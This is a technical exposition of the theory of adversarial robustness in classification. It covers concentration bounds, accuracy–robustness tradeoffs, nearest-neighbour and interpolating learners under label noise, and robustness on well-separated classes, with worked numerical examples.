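1. The region with other labels covers at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, if we enlarge such a region by all points within r of it, the result covers at least as much as an enlarged half-sphere.
2. An enlarged half-sphere misses at most a fraction √(π/8) exp(−(d − 1)r²/2) of the surface.
3. The safe inputs all lie in the part that the enlarged region misses, and the class has at most V times that fraction of its probability there.

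Suppose two classes are spread evenly over the unit sphere, one in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern. The Bayes optimal classifier g has its boundary at the equator and is always right. The share of inputs within 0.1 of the equator is 10% in three dimensions, 23% in ten, 68% in a hundred and 99.8% in a thousand. So although g is perfectly accurate, its astuteness at r = 0.1 is 0.002 when d = 1,000. In this example, however, crossing the equator also changes the true class.

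Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube rather than on a sphere. For the Euclidean norm, the corresponding bound is

1 − U exp(−πr²)/(2πr),

where U is the highest density of the class. Shafahi and colleagues print 2π instead of π in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct. If a class fills half the cube evenly, U is 2, and at r = 1 at least 98.6% of its inputs are misclassified or vulnerable. The dimension does not appear in the bound, but the same Euclidean distance spreads over more coordinates as d grows. At r = 1 the adversary can change every value by 0.036 in an image with 784 pixels, and by only 0.0014 in a colour image of 400 × 400 pixels.

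*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves a related result for classifiers that misclassify a constant share of inputs in concentrated spaces, where most of the probability lies close to any set that is not too small. For example, on the uniform sphere with d = 1,000, at least 99% of the surface lies within 0.15 of any set of errors that covers 1% of it. A learner that is slightly less accurate than g in such a space may therefore have an error close to almost every input.

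### The bounds require classes that are spread out

The constants V and U become very large when a class occupies a small region, which makes the bounds vacuous. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives an example on the sphere. The distance of one class from a fixed point P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density is unbounded near P. With equally likely classes and r = 0.01, the classifier g is robustly correct on nine tenths of the first class and almost all of the second, so its astuteness is about 0.95 however high the dimension.

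Pal and colleagues also prove that some concentration is necessary for robustness. If a classifier has astuteness of at least 1 − δ at Euclidean radius r, then at least one class has a probability of at least 1 − δ on a set with volume at most C exp(−dr), where C is the volume of the region with that label. This is because the safe part of a region excludes everything within r of its edge, which leaves very little volume in high dimensions. For example, shrinking a ball from radius 1 to 0.9 in a hundred dimensions leaves 0.003% of its volume.

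The classes also have to be separated, because two classes could occupy the same small-volume set. Pal and colleagues show that if each class has a probability of at least 1 − δ on its own set, and at most γ within 2r of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has an astuteness of at least 1 − δ − γ.

Real images seem to be concentrated in a small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class of vegetable-seed photographs in a box aligned with the class's main directions of variation. The box's volume was typically about exp(−0.80d) at 32 × 32 pixels and exp(−2.91d) at 96 × 96. These are rough estimates, since each class had only 300 original photographs, plus about a hundred altered copies of each photograph. But at volumes anywhere near this small, the cube bound is negative, so it rules nothing out.

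Attacks on neural networks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose. For one network trained on attacked images, the mean squared change per value at which 90% of attacks succeeded fell from 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. In Euclidean distance these are about 2.9 and 3.2, so the total change was similar even though the larger image had 39 times as many values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

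### When high accuracy rules out robustness

In the Gaussian example, no classifier could withstand the adversary. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a distribution where a robust classifier exists, but g is not robust. This distribution adds a coordinate, x₁, which equals the true label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are weak features as before, with mean ya and standard deviation 1.

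Take p = 0.95, d = 900 and a = 0.1. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ has an accuracy of 0.95. Its astuteness is also 0.95 for every r below 1, because the adversary cannot change the sign. The Bayes optimal classifier combines x₁ with the 900 weak features and reaches an accuracy of 0.9995. But at r = 0.2 the adversary can move the mean of every weak feature from ya to −ya, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to below 0.01 even if x₁ is unchanged.

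Tsipras and colleagues prove that every highly accurate classifier has this problem. If the accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the astuteness at any r ≥ 2a is at most

δp/(1 − p).

To prove this, let u be a classifier's error rate on unaltered examples where x₁ matches the label, and v its error rate on those where it does not. The overall error rate is pu + (1 − p)v, which is at most δ. Let the adversary subtract 2ay from every weak feature.

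1. An example where x₁ matched y now looks exactly like an unaltered example of the opposite class where x₁ does not match. The classifier predicts y only if it would have erred on that unaltered example, which has probability v.
2. An example where x₁ did not match y now looks like an unaltered example of the opposite class where x₁ does match. The classifier predicts y with probability u.
3. The accuracy under attack is therefore pv + (1 − p)u. Since p is at least 1/2, this is at most p/(1 − p) times pu + (1 − p)v, and hence at most δp/(1 − p).

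With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy can have an astuteness of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy can have an astuteness of at most 76%. At 95% accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and the classifier based on x₁ attains it.

More data cannot remove this conflict, because the theorem also covers g. Ordinary training can also lead to the fragile solution. Tsipras and colleagues show that a linear support vector machine, fitted to the full distribution rather than a sample, has accuracy above 99% but astuteness below 1% when a ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. They built the distribution to make the conflict provable, so their result shows that the most accurate and most astute classifiers can differ, but not how often they do in practice.

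### Outside the support, accuracy does not determine the labels

In the variant of the running example with inputs only on [0, 0.1] and [0.9, 1], any labelling of the gap gives the best possible accuracy, 0.95. If the label changes at 1/2, every input is at least 0.4 away from the change, so astuteness at r = 0.1 is also 0.95. A classifier that instead labels the gap +1 from 0.1 to 0.5 and −1 from 0.5 to 0.9 is still Bayes optimal, but its astuteness at r = 0.1 is zero, because the adversary can move any input into the wrongly labelled gap by shifting it at most 0.1.

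A simple linear classifier can be almost as fragile as this odd-looking labelling. Petersen and Zech give an example where all the inputs lie on a line segment in a larger space. In two dimensions, let the inputs be uniform on the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, with the sign of the first coordinate as the label. Any straight boundary through the origin, other than the axis itself, separates the classes perfectly. With a vertical boundary, an input's distance to the boundary is its distance from the origin, so astuteness is 1 − r. With a boundary about six degrees from the horizontal, that distance is ten times smaller and astuteness is 1 − 10r. At r = 0.05 the two classifiers have astuteness 0.95 and 0.5, and at r = 0.1 they have 0.9 and zero. Both are equally accurate, and each further dimension adds a direction in which the boundary can tilt without reducing accuracy.

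Perturbed images plausibly fall outside the support of the data distribution. Petersen and Zech point out that a photograph of a panda with a little added noise is no longer a photograph, though people still see a panda. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if a ground-truth classifier, which represents human judgement, gives the same label before and after. Under this definition, places inside the support where the conditional class probability crosses 1/2 do not count as adversarial examples, and a Bayes optimal classifier can have adversarial examples only outside the support.

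Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, also note that the Bayes optimal rule need not be unique. They show that accuracy and robustness do not conflict, even if every change of label counts as adversarial, if, for some Bayes optimal rule, the probability that an input lies within r of a change of label is zero. The variant with the gap meets this condition for r below 0.4, with the rule whose threshold is at 1/2. The original running example fails it for every r above zero, because inputs occur arbitrarily close to 1/2.

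### Boundary susceptibility and the cost of an attack

When the condition fails, how much g loses depends on how many inputs are near the boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, define the boundary susceptibility of a classifier f as

Bᵣ(f) = probability that f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ within distance r of x,

where x is a fresh input. For a given classifier this depends only on where the inputs lie, not on their labels, so we could estimate it from unlabelled data.

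Let E₀(f) be the ordinary excess risk, which is the error rate of f minus the Bayes error R*. Let Eᵣ(f) be the adversarial excess risk, 1 − Aᵣ(f) − R*. Both use the ordinary Bayes error as the benchmark, rather than the best result possible against the adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every classifier, every distribution and every r,

½(E₀(f) + Bᵣ(f)) ≤ Eᵣ(f) ≤ E₀(f) + Bᵣ(f).

It is enough to prove this at each input x and then average over μ. Let c = |2η(x) − 1|, the increase in error from disagreeing with g at x. The Bayes error at x is (1 − c)/2. Let e be the ordinary excess risk of f at x, which is 0 if f agrees with g there and c if it does not.

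1. If f has the same label everywhere within r of x, the adversary can achieve nothing. The adversarial excess risk at x is e, and x adds nothing to the boundary susceptibility. The inequality holds because e lies between e/2 and e.
2. If f has both labels within r of x, the adversary can always reach a wrong one, whatever y is. The adversarial risk at x is 1, so the excess is 1 − (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2. Here x adds 1 to the boundary susceptibility, so we need (1 + c)/2 to lie between (e + 1)/2 and e + 1. It does, because 0 ≤ e ≤ c ≤ 1.

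For the Bayes optimal classifier, E₀(g) = 0, so the adversary's gain is between half of the boundary susceptibility and all of it. In the running example at r = 0.1, the inputs from 0.4 to 0.6 are susceptible and Bᵣ(g) = 0.2. The adversarial excess risk is 0.75 − 0.64 = 0.11, which is within the theorem's bounds of 0.1 and 0.2, and the other examples also satisfy the theorem.

| Bayes optimal classifier for | r | Accuracy | Astuteness | Adversarial excess risk | Boundary susceptibility |
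|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Oscillating η | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Gaussian classes, d = 900 | 0.1 | 0.9987 | 0.5 | 0.4987 | 0.5 |
| Two hemispheres, d = 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Gap with reversed labels | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Line segment, tilted boundary | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Where the excess falls within the range depends on how noisy the labels near the boundary are. If the labels are certain, as with the hemispheres, g classifies every susceptible input correctly without an adversary, so the excess equals the full boundary susceptibility. If the two labels are almost equally likely, as in the running example, g already misclassifies nearly half of the susceptible inputs, and only the rest add to the excess. Zhang and colleagues also give an exact version, in which Eᵣ(f) equals E₀(f) plus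 the probability that f classifies x correctly but assigns a different label to some point within distance r of x. For g in the running example, that probability is r + r².

The constant classifier, by contrast, has zero boundary susceptibility, so its adversarial excess risk equals its ordinary excess risk, which is 1/4 at every radius in the running example.

The theorem also applies to a learner at any sample size. If the learner is consistent, E₀ tends to zero, so the learner's astuteness approaches the Bayes accuracy exactly when its boundary susceptibility tends to zero. A consistent learner's boundary susceptibility need not tend to zero, as the example with ten shrinking reversed intervals showed.

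## Learners less robust than their limit: few neighbours and memorised noise

The ten reversed intervals were contrived, but familiar learners can fail in the same way. To separate their failures from those of the Bayes optimal classifier g, we use a distribution on which g is as robust as possible. The inputs are uniform on [0,1] and η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, so g always predicts +1. No perturbation changes its prediction, so its astuteness is 0.9 at every radius. The adversary's radius is r = 0.01.

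### A fixed number of neighbours

With 10,000 training points, about 200 lie within 0.01 of a typical input, and about 20 of these have the minority label −1. The adversary can fool the 1-nearest neighbour rule by moving the input onto one of those 20. The chance that all 200 points are labelled +1 is 0.9^200, less than one in a billion. So the rule's astuteness is practically zero, although its accuracy is about 0.82.

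Five neighbours do much better on unaltered inputs. The majority of five labels is wrong with probability 0.0086, which gives an accuracy of 0.893. But, as in the earlier example with 25 neighbours, the adversary can choose among separate groups. The 200 points form 40 blocks of five with independent majorities, so the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.0086)^40 ≈ 0.29.

With 100,000 training points there are 400 blocks, and the chance is 0.97. These figures are lower bounds, because the adversary can also use overlapping groups of five. Counting those groups raises the 0.29 to more than 0.5.

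The same calculation for other values of k gives the chance of a wrong majority in at least one separate block within 0.01 of the input:

| k | Limiting accuracy | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.820 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.893 | 0.29 | 0.97 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |
| 11 | 0.8998 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.995 |
| 25 | 0.9000 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.001 |

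In every row the chance tends to 1 as n grows, so more data makes the classifier less robust. For k = 25, however, the chance becomes substantial only at several billion training points. With noisier labels, the classifier fails at a smaller n. In the earlier example with η(x) = 0.7, it already failed at a million points with k = 25.

Wang and colleagues prove the general result. For fixed k, the robustness radius of the k-nearest neighbour classifier at a point x of the support converges in probability to zero if

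1. the inputs have a probability density,
2. η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, and
3. η is continuous in a neighbourhood of x.

The first condition excludes distributions concentrated on a few isolated points, where a small perturbation may not change the nearest neighbours. It is stricter than necessary, since a density along a curve or surface inside the space would also be enough. The second condition ensures that both labels occur at x, and the third ensures that both occur near x.

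The proof generalises the block-counting argument. By continuity, we can find, for any small distance ε, a region within ε of x where each label has probability at least some a > 0.

1. Place m disjoint balls in this region, each with positive probability.
2. When n is large enough, each ball almost certainly contains at least k training points. The k nearest neighbours of its centre then all lie inside it. Since the balls are disjoint, the neighbours of different centres have independent labels.
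3. At any one centre, all k neighbours have the label +1 with probability at least a^k. The chance that this happens at none of the m centres is at most (1 − a^k)^m, which we can make as small as we like by choosing m large. The same holds for the label −1.
4. So the classifier almost certainly predicts +1 at one centre and −1 at another. Whatever it predicts at x, one of these two predictions is different, and the robustness radius at x is at most ε.

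Requiring all k labels to agree simplifies the proof but makes it use far more balls than necessary. With η = 0.9 and k = 5, the probability that all five labels are −1 is only 0.00001, so the argument needs about 460,000 balls to find such a group with 99% probability. A wrong majority is enough to change the prediction, and finding one with the same probability takes only 536 balls.

In the running example, the theorem applies to every input except the two endpoints. So although the accuracy of the 1-nearest neighbour rule tends to 2/3, its astuteness tends to zero at every positive radius.

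### Enough neighbours to control every ball

The remedy is the uniform convergence described earlier, which Wang and colleagues obtain with a k of order √(dn log n).

This k comes from bounding how far the share of all n training points that lie in a given ball and have the label +1 can differ from its expected value. For a ball chosen in advance, the difference is at most about 1/√n. The adversary can choose among infinitely many balls, but balls can separate n points into inside and outside in at most about n^(d+1) ways. Because large deviations are exponentially unlikely, allowing for this many cases raises the bound only to about √(d log n / n), which holds for all balls at once with high probability.

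The k nearest neighbours of a point make up a share k/n of the sample. If η is at least 1/2 + Δ throughout the ball that contains them, the expected share with the label +1 exceeds half of k/n by at least Δk/n. The majority is correct when this surplus is larger than the deviation, which requires

k > √(dn log n)/Δ,

up to a constant factor. The classifier then agrees with g at every point whose surrounding ball of probability about k/n keeps η at least Δ away from 1/2, on the same side. If this is true of every point within r of x, the robustness radius at x is at least r.

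In the running example, this guarantee covers the inputs above

1/2 + r + k/(2n) + Δ

and their mirror image below 1/2. The robust region of g starts at 1/2 + r, so the last two terms are the price of a finite sample. With n = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, k is about 3,000, and at r = 0.01 the guarantee starts at 0.76 instead of 0.51. With a hundred million points and Δ = 0.01, it starts at 0.54. If Δ and k/n both tend to zero, the learner's astuteness approaches that of g.

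For n = 10,000 and d = 10, √(dn log n) is about 960, nearly a tenth of the sample, and dividing by Δ = 0.1 gives almost the whole sample. For the 2,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the square root alone is about 3,450, more than the number of images. They consider such values of k too high for practical use and propose a 1-nearest neighbour rule on a pruned training set instead. Their condition is conservative because the share of points in a small ball fluctuates less than the bound allows. Later work requires only that k grow faster than log n.

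Zhang and colleagues also find that a classifier should average over wider regions when it faces an adversary. Their classifier divides the space into cells and fits a polynomial to the labels in each. For ordinary accuracy, the best cell width is about n^(−1/(2β+d)), where β measures the smoothness of η. Under attack, the width should not fall below about r^(1/(β+1)), where r is the perturbation radius. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, this minimum is 0.1, or ten times r. Cells this wide also smooth over places where η crosses 1/2 only briefly. A classifier that followed η there would gain little accuracy and would be vulnerable at every input within r of the crossing.

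### Fitting every label and still converging

Many modern methods average much less than this. They interpolate, meaning that they fit every training label exactly, including the minority labels, and they often still predict well. The 1-nearest neighbour rule interpolates because each training point is its own nearest neighbour, but it is not consistent when labels are noisy.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, construct a rule that interpolates and is consistent. It takes a vote among the k nearest neighbours of x, in which a neighbour at distance t has a weight proportional to

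(t/T)^(−s), with 0 < s < d/2,

where T is the distance to the next neighbour after these k. As x approaches a training point, that point's weight grows without limit, so the rule reproduces its label. At most inputs, though, the k neighbours share the vote. The condition s < d/2 keeps the average squared weight finite, so one neighbour rarely outweighs all the others. This does not conflict with Stone's theorem, which requires the largest weight to be small on average, not at every input. If the inputs are uniform and η changes at most in proportion to distance, choosing k of order n^(2/(2+d)) even gives the best possible rate for estimating η.

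In an example with η = 0.9, n = 10,000, k = 100 and s = 0.4, the other 99 neighbours outvote a single −1 label unless its weight exceeds about 130. That happens only when x is within about 5 × 10⁻⁶ T of the −1 point. The sample contains about 1,000 points labelled −1, and the misclassified regions around them cover about 0.005% of the interval, so the accuracy is 0.9 to three decimal places. But a typical input has about 20 of these regions within 0.01, so the astuteness at that radius is practically zero. As n and k grow, the regions become more numerous and closer together while their total probability tends to zero.

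Belkin and colleagues prove that every consistent interpolating classifier behaves like this if the inputs have a positive density on a bounded, closed region and η is strictly between 0 and 1 throughout. Finitely many balls of radius ε cover the region. With enough data, each ball almost certainly contains a training point whose label differs from the prediction of g. The classifier reproduces that label, so every input is within 2ε of a disagreement with g. This argument doesn't use consistency, which only ensures that the total probability of the disagreements tends to zero, so they hardly ever show up in ordinary test data.

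In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) compares the result to raisin bread, where the raisins are spread throughout the loaf but take up a negligible part of its volume. A random perturbation almost always misses the raisins, but a targeted search easily finds one. Belkin thinks this is plausibly one of several effects that combine to produce adversarial examples in practice.

Interpolation can even improve test accuracy. In *Benefit of Interpolation in Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) study the same weights for different values of s. The rule is ordinary k-nearest neighbours when s = 0 and becomes the 1-nearest neighbour rule as s grows without limit. They find that the error on unaltered inputs falls and then rises as s increases. Under suitable smoothness conditions, a slightly interpolating rule is therefore more accurate than ordinary k-nearest neighbours, although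 it misclassifies points close to almost every input.

### How much label noise is enough?

The density result holds in the limit, without a sample size. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, supply one. In their setting each input has a true label, and random noise flips each training label with probability q. The adversarial risk is the probability that the classifier assigns a wrong label somewhere within r of a fresh input, judged by the true label of that input. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that cover the support. If the number of training points is at least

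(8N/q) log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier that fits the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4.

The proof uses balls of radius r/2 that each have a reasonable share of the probability and together hold a large part of one class. With this much data, each ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled training point. Any two points in a ball are at most r apart, so every input of that class in these balls is vulnerable. The theorem holds however the classifier labels the points between the training data.

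The example with η = 0.9 fits this setting, with +1 as the true label everywhere and q = 0.1. At r = 0.01, a hundred balls cover the interval, and for δ = 0.05 the theorem requires about 66,000 training points. The direct count shows that far fewer are enough. With 1,000 training points, an input has on average two mislabelled points within 0.01 of it, and about 86% of inputs have at least one.

In high dimension the requirement becomes impossible to meet in practice. Covering all possible 784-pixel images with ℓ∞ balls of radius r = 0.2 takes more than 10^500 balls, yet label noise visibly harms networks trained on 50,000 such images. Even if real images vary in far fewer directions, Paleka and Sanyal calculate that the data would need fewer than two dimensions to match the measured effect of noise on one image network, which is not realistic.

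A better proof cannot close this gap without further assumptions. Suppose inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the true label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2, and perturbations have a Euclidean radius below 1/4. Even with 1.01^d noisy training points, some classifier fits them all and has an adversarial risk that tends to zero as d grows. The training points are so far apart that the classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny region that few inputs can be perturbed into.

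Whether a learner finds such a classifier depends on how it labels the space between training points. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs on a line in the plane. One kind of classifier gives each mislabelled point a tiny interval on the line. A second kind also adds a wide bar just above the line, like the top of a T. Both fit the same labels and are equally accurate on the line, but an adversary who can move inputs upwards can push any input beneath the bar into it. With a number of training points of order 1/q, the second kind already has an adversarial risk bounded away from zero, while the first can keep its adversarial risk proportional to r.

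The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Uniform noise is almost as harmful as poisoning, in which an adversary chooses where to put the wrong labels. If we double the perturbation radius and enlarge the training set by a logarithmic factor, uniform noise forces at least half the adversarial risk that the worst placement could. Wrong labels confined to rare kinds of input do less harm because few test inputs are near them.

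Human labelling mistakes seem to be of this milder kind. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every label in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. They compared the original labels, labels chosen by a majority of three human annotators, and labels with uniform noise at the annotators' error rate, about 9% for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. Under a standard attack, networks trained with uniform noise made more errors than those trained with human noise on both collections. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled were also less typical than average, measured by how much the network's loss on an image rises when that image is left out of training.

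### The price of an exact fit in regression

These results show that interpolation can be harmful, but they don't establish how much worse the best interpolating rule is than the best rule of any kind. Peng and Yang (2026) answer this question for predicting numbers rather than labels in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. Each training value is f(x) plus random noise, where f is an unknown smooth function. The adversarial risk is the average, over inputs x, of the largest squared difference between f(x) and the learner's prediction at any point within r of x.

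Some interpolating rules, which fit the training data exactly, converge as fast as any method when there is no adversary. If an adversary can move the input by up to r, fitting n training points exactly in d dimensions adds a term of order nr^d to the risk while nr^d is small. This term is roughly the chance that a training point lies within r of the input, in which case the adversary can move the input to that point, where the prediction reproduces the noise in its label. Once r reaches about n^(−1/d), the risk of even the best interpolating rule no longer tends to zero. At slightly larger radii the risk grows without limit, and predicting zero everywhere is better.

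Very small attacks are enough to harm a learner that fits its training data exactly. In one dimension, if f changes at most in proportion to distance, the best unrestricted method keeps its ordinary rate of convergence for attack radii up to about n^(−1/3). For methods that must fit the data exactly, the limit is about n^(−5/3). For n = 10,000, these radii are about 0.05 and 0.0000002, ignoring constants.

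A looser fit removes the problem only if it is loose enough to avoid fitting the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the largest of n noise terms is of order √(log n). Peng and Yang show that a rule allowed to miss each training value by a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n) can match the best unrestricted rate. If the allowed error grows only as a smaller power of log n, the risk at radii of n^(−1/d) or more falls more slowly than any power of n.

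In simulations with one-dimensional inputs, Peng and Yang compared an ordinary local polynomial fit with an interpolating fit whose weights grow without limit at the training points. For one test function and 80 training points, the two fits had similar errors of 0.072 and 0.093 without an adversary. With an adversary at r = 0.05, the errors were 0.158 and 0.827. For another function at r = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 reduced the ordinary fit's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating fit's from 1.233 to 2.246. They call this the curse of sample size.

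They saw a similar pattern in a neural network trained on 300 cars to predict fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the network fitted the training values more and more closely. Its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its adversarial error, measured under perturbations of up to 0.1, more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The ordinary error was lowest after 30 passes and the adversarial error after 20.

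## Well-separated classes: which learners become robust

The failures so far involved noisy labels, classes within the adversary's reach, or contrived labellings. Suppose instead that every label is certain and inputs with different labels are far apart. Formally, a distribution is r-separated if there are two sets, T₊ and T₋, such that inputs labelled +1 always fall in T₊, inputs labelled −1 always fall in T₋, and every point of T₊ is more than 2r from every point of T₋. Balls of radius r around points of T₊ do not overlap those around points of T₋, so a classifier that predicts +1 within r of T₊ and −1 everywhere else has astuteness 1 at radius r.

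A gap between the inputs does not guarantee that the classes are separated. In the variant of the running example with inputs on [0, 0.1] and [0.9, 1], the gap is wide, but both labels occur on each side of it. The theory of Zhang and colleagues does not cover separated classes because it assumes that the inputs have a positive density throughout a cube.

In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) argue that separation is a reasonable assumption at the small radii used to test image classifiers. Researchers choose the radius r so that no perturbation of that size changes what an image shows. If a cat image and a dog image were within 2r of each other, their midpoint would be within r of both and would have to show both a cat and a dog. This argument assumes that every image has one true label. Whether real image datasets are separated still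 has to be measured.

### Consistent learners that mislabel the gap

Consistency does not guarantee robustness, even on r-separated data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) give an example with the histogram rule. Inputs labelled +1 are uniform on [0, 1/4), inputs labelled −1 are uniform on (1/2, 1], and the classes are equally likely. The classes are 0.25 apart, so the distribution is 0.1-separated.

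The rule starts from the cell [0, 1] and soon creates the cell [1/4, 1/2). This cell never receives a training point, so the rule gives it the default label, −1, and never splits it.

This doesn't affect accuracy, which tends to 1. But at r = 0.1 the adversary can push any +1 input above 0.15 into the empty cell. Those inputs make up two fifths of the +1 class and one fifth of all inputs, so astuteness stays at 0.8 however much data we collect. With +1 as the default label, the −1 inputs below 0.6 would be vulnerable instead, and astuteness would be 0.9. Neither label gives an astuteness of 1, because the empty cell borders both classes.

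Their other example is a kernel classifier. The input is −1 with probability 0.1 and +1 with probability 0.9, and its label is always its sign. The two points are 2 apart, and the adversary's radius is 0.3. The kernel is Gaussian up to a distance of 0.2 and flat beyond it, so a training point at distance t has a vote of strength

exp(−(min(t, 0.2)/h)²).

(The printed formula divides the distance by h before applying the cap. No vote is then weaker than 96% of the strongest, so the larger class wins even at −1, and the classifier is not consistent. With the cap applied first, it behaves as they describe.)

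At the input −1, the training points at −1 have weight 1 and those at +1 have weight exp(−(0.2/h)²), which is about 10⁻⁷ for h = 0.05, so the prediction is correct. At −0.7, every training point is more than 0.2 away, so all the points have equal weight and the classifier predicts the majority class, which has 90% of the points. The accuracy is 1, but the astuteness at r = 0.3 is 0.9.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude that, for non-parametric methods, the training algorithm is mostly responsible for adversarial examples. This must be right for separated classes, because a perfectly astute classifier exists and the learner fails to find it. It does not hold for distributions like the Gaussian classes in 900 dimensions, where no classifier can withstand the adversary.

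### Why a single nearest neighbour is enough

The 1-nearest neighbour rule labels the gap correctly without modification, and the triangle inequality is enough to prove it. Suppose that x has the label +1, that the nearest training point labelled +1 is at distance s, and that every training point labelled −1 is at distance at least s + δ. If the adversary moves x by t, the distance to that +1 point is at most s + t, and the distance to any −1 point is at least s + δ − t. The +1 point therefore remains closer as long as t is below δ/2.

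If the data are r-separated, every −1 training point is more than 2r from x, so δ is more than 2r − s. The prediction is then correct everywhere within

r − s/2

of x. For an input in the training set, s is 0. For a fresh input, s tends to zero as the sample grows, so the astuteness of the rule tends to 1 at every radius below r.

In the example with two intervals, the boundary lies halfway between the largest +1 training point and the smallest −1 training point. With a hundred training points, it is typically close to 0.377. Any boundary between 0.35 and 0.4 gives an astuteness of 1 at r = 0.1, so a small sample is enough. The collapse that Wang and colleagues proved for a fixed number of neighbours does not occur here, because it requires both labels to have positive probability at the same input.

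The term s/2 explains why the definition of r-consistency uses two slightly different radii. A learner is r-consistent if, for every distribution and every γ between 0 and r, its astuteness at radius r − γ eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best astuteness possible at radius r, with probability as close to 1 as we like. On r-separated data, that best astuteness is 1. The definition allows the small gap γ because a boundary learned from a finite sample is slightly out of place. There may be no room for this error if the classes come as close as 2r, but if they are farther apart, we can do without the gap. The two intervals are also 0.12-separated, so applying the result at radius 0.12 with γ = 0.02 shows that astuteness tends to 1 at radius 0.1 itself.

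The argument also assumes that the learner and the adversary use the same distance. Hagai and Weiss consider a nearest neighbour rule that uses Euclidean distance against an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of r. Their guarantee requires the classes to be 2r√d apart, which is 5.6 for images of 784 pixels and r = 0.1. This is a worst-case requirement, so the rule may be robust even when the classes are closer together.

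### Distant votes must vanish throughout the ball

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri extend the result to weight functions in general by strengthening the locality condition in Stone's theorem, which limits the weight of distant training points only at x itself. Their condition, uniform locality, limits this weight at every point x′ that the adversary can reach. For every a and b with 0 < a < b, the training points farther than b from x′ have some total weight at x′, and the largest such total over all x′ within a of x must tend to zero, on average over x and the sample.

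The distance b must exceed a because the adversary may move x by a into an empty region. The closest training points may then be about a away, so the classifier must count votes from points that far away.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that a weight function with uniform locality is r-consistent on every r-separated distribution. Their proof covers most of the distribution with small balls. A shorter argument is to fix γ and apply uniform locality with a = r − γ and b = r. Let Z(x) be the maximum, over all x′ within r − γ of x, of the total weight at x′ on training points farther than r from x′.

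1. Take an input x with the label +1 and any x′ within r − γ of it. Every −1 training point is more than 2r from x, so it is more than r + γ from x′.
2. All the −1 training points are therefore among the distant points, and their total weight at x′ is at most Z(x).
3. The weights at x′ sum to 1. If Z(x) is below 1/2, the +1 training points have more than half the weight at every such x′. The classifier then predicts +1 throughout the ball of radius r − γ. The same argument works for inputs labelled −1.
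4. The probability that Z(x) is at least 1/2 is at most twice the average of Z. The average astuteness at r − γ is therefore at least 1 − 2E[Z], which tends to 1.

The capped kernel fails the condition. An adversary with a reach of 0.3 can move an input from −1 to −0.7, where the distant points at +1 have 90% of the weight. Moving an input from +1 to 0.7 gives the points at −1 only 10% of the weight. The average of Z is therefore about 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 at every sample size. Stone's locality still holds, because it is evaluated only at −1 and +1 themselves.

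The histogram rule fails at step 3 because an empty cell contains no votes. There are then no weights to sum to 1, so the rule assigns the default label.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri note that when classes are well separated, Stone's locality condition alone is enough for accuracy. The other two conditions, limited influence and many voters, are unnecessary. Many voters are needed to average out label noise, which well-separated classes don't have.

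### Any k that is small compared with n

The k-nearest neighbour rule has uniform locality whenever k/n tends to zero. Let c > 0 be small enough that a + 2c < b. A finite number of balls of radius c, each with probability at least some α > 0, hold almost all the probability. Once n is large, each ball almost certainly contains at least αn/2 training points, which is more than k. If x lies in one of these balls and the adversary moves it by at most a, at least k training points are within a + 2c of the new position. This distance is less than b, so the rule gives no weight to training points farther than b from the new position.

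So k can grow at any rate slower than n, or stay at 1. For accuracy on noisy data, k also has to tend to infinity.

The two intervals illustrate what happens if k does not become small compared with n. If k is a fixed share q of the sample, the boundary settles at

0.375 + q/8.

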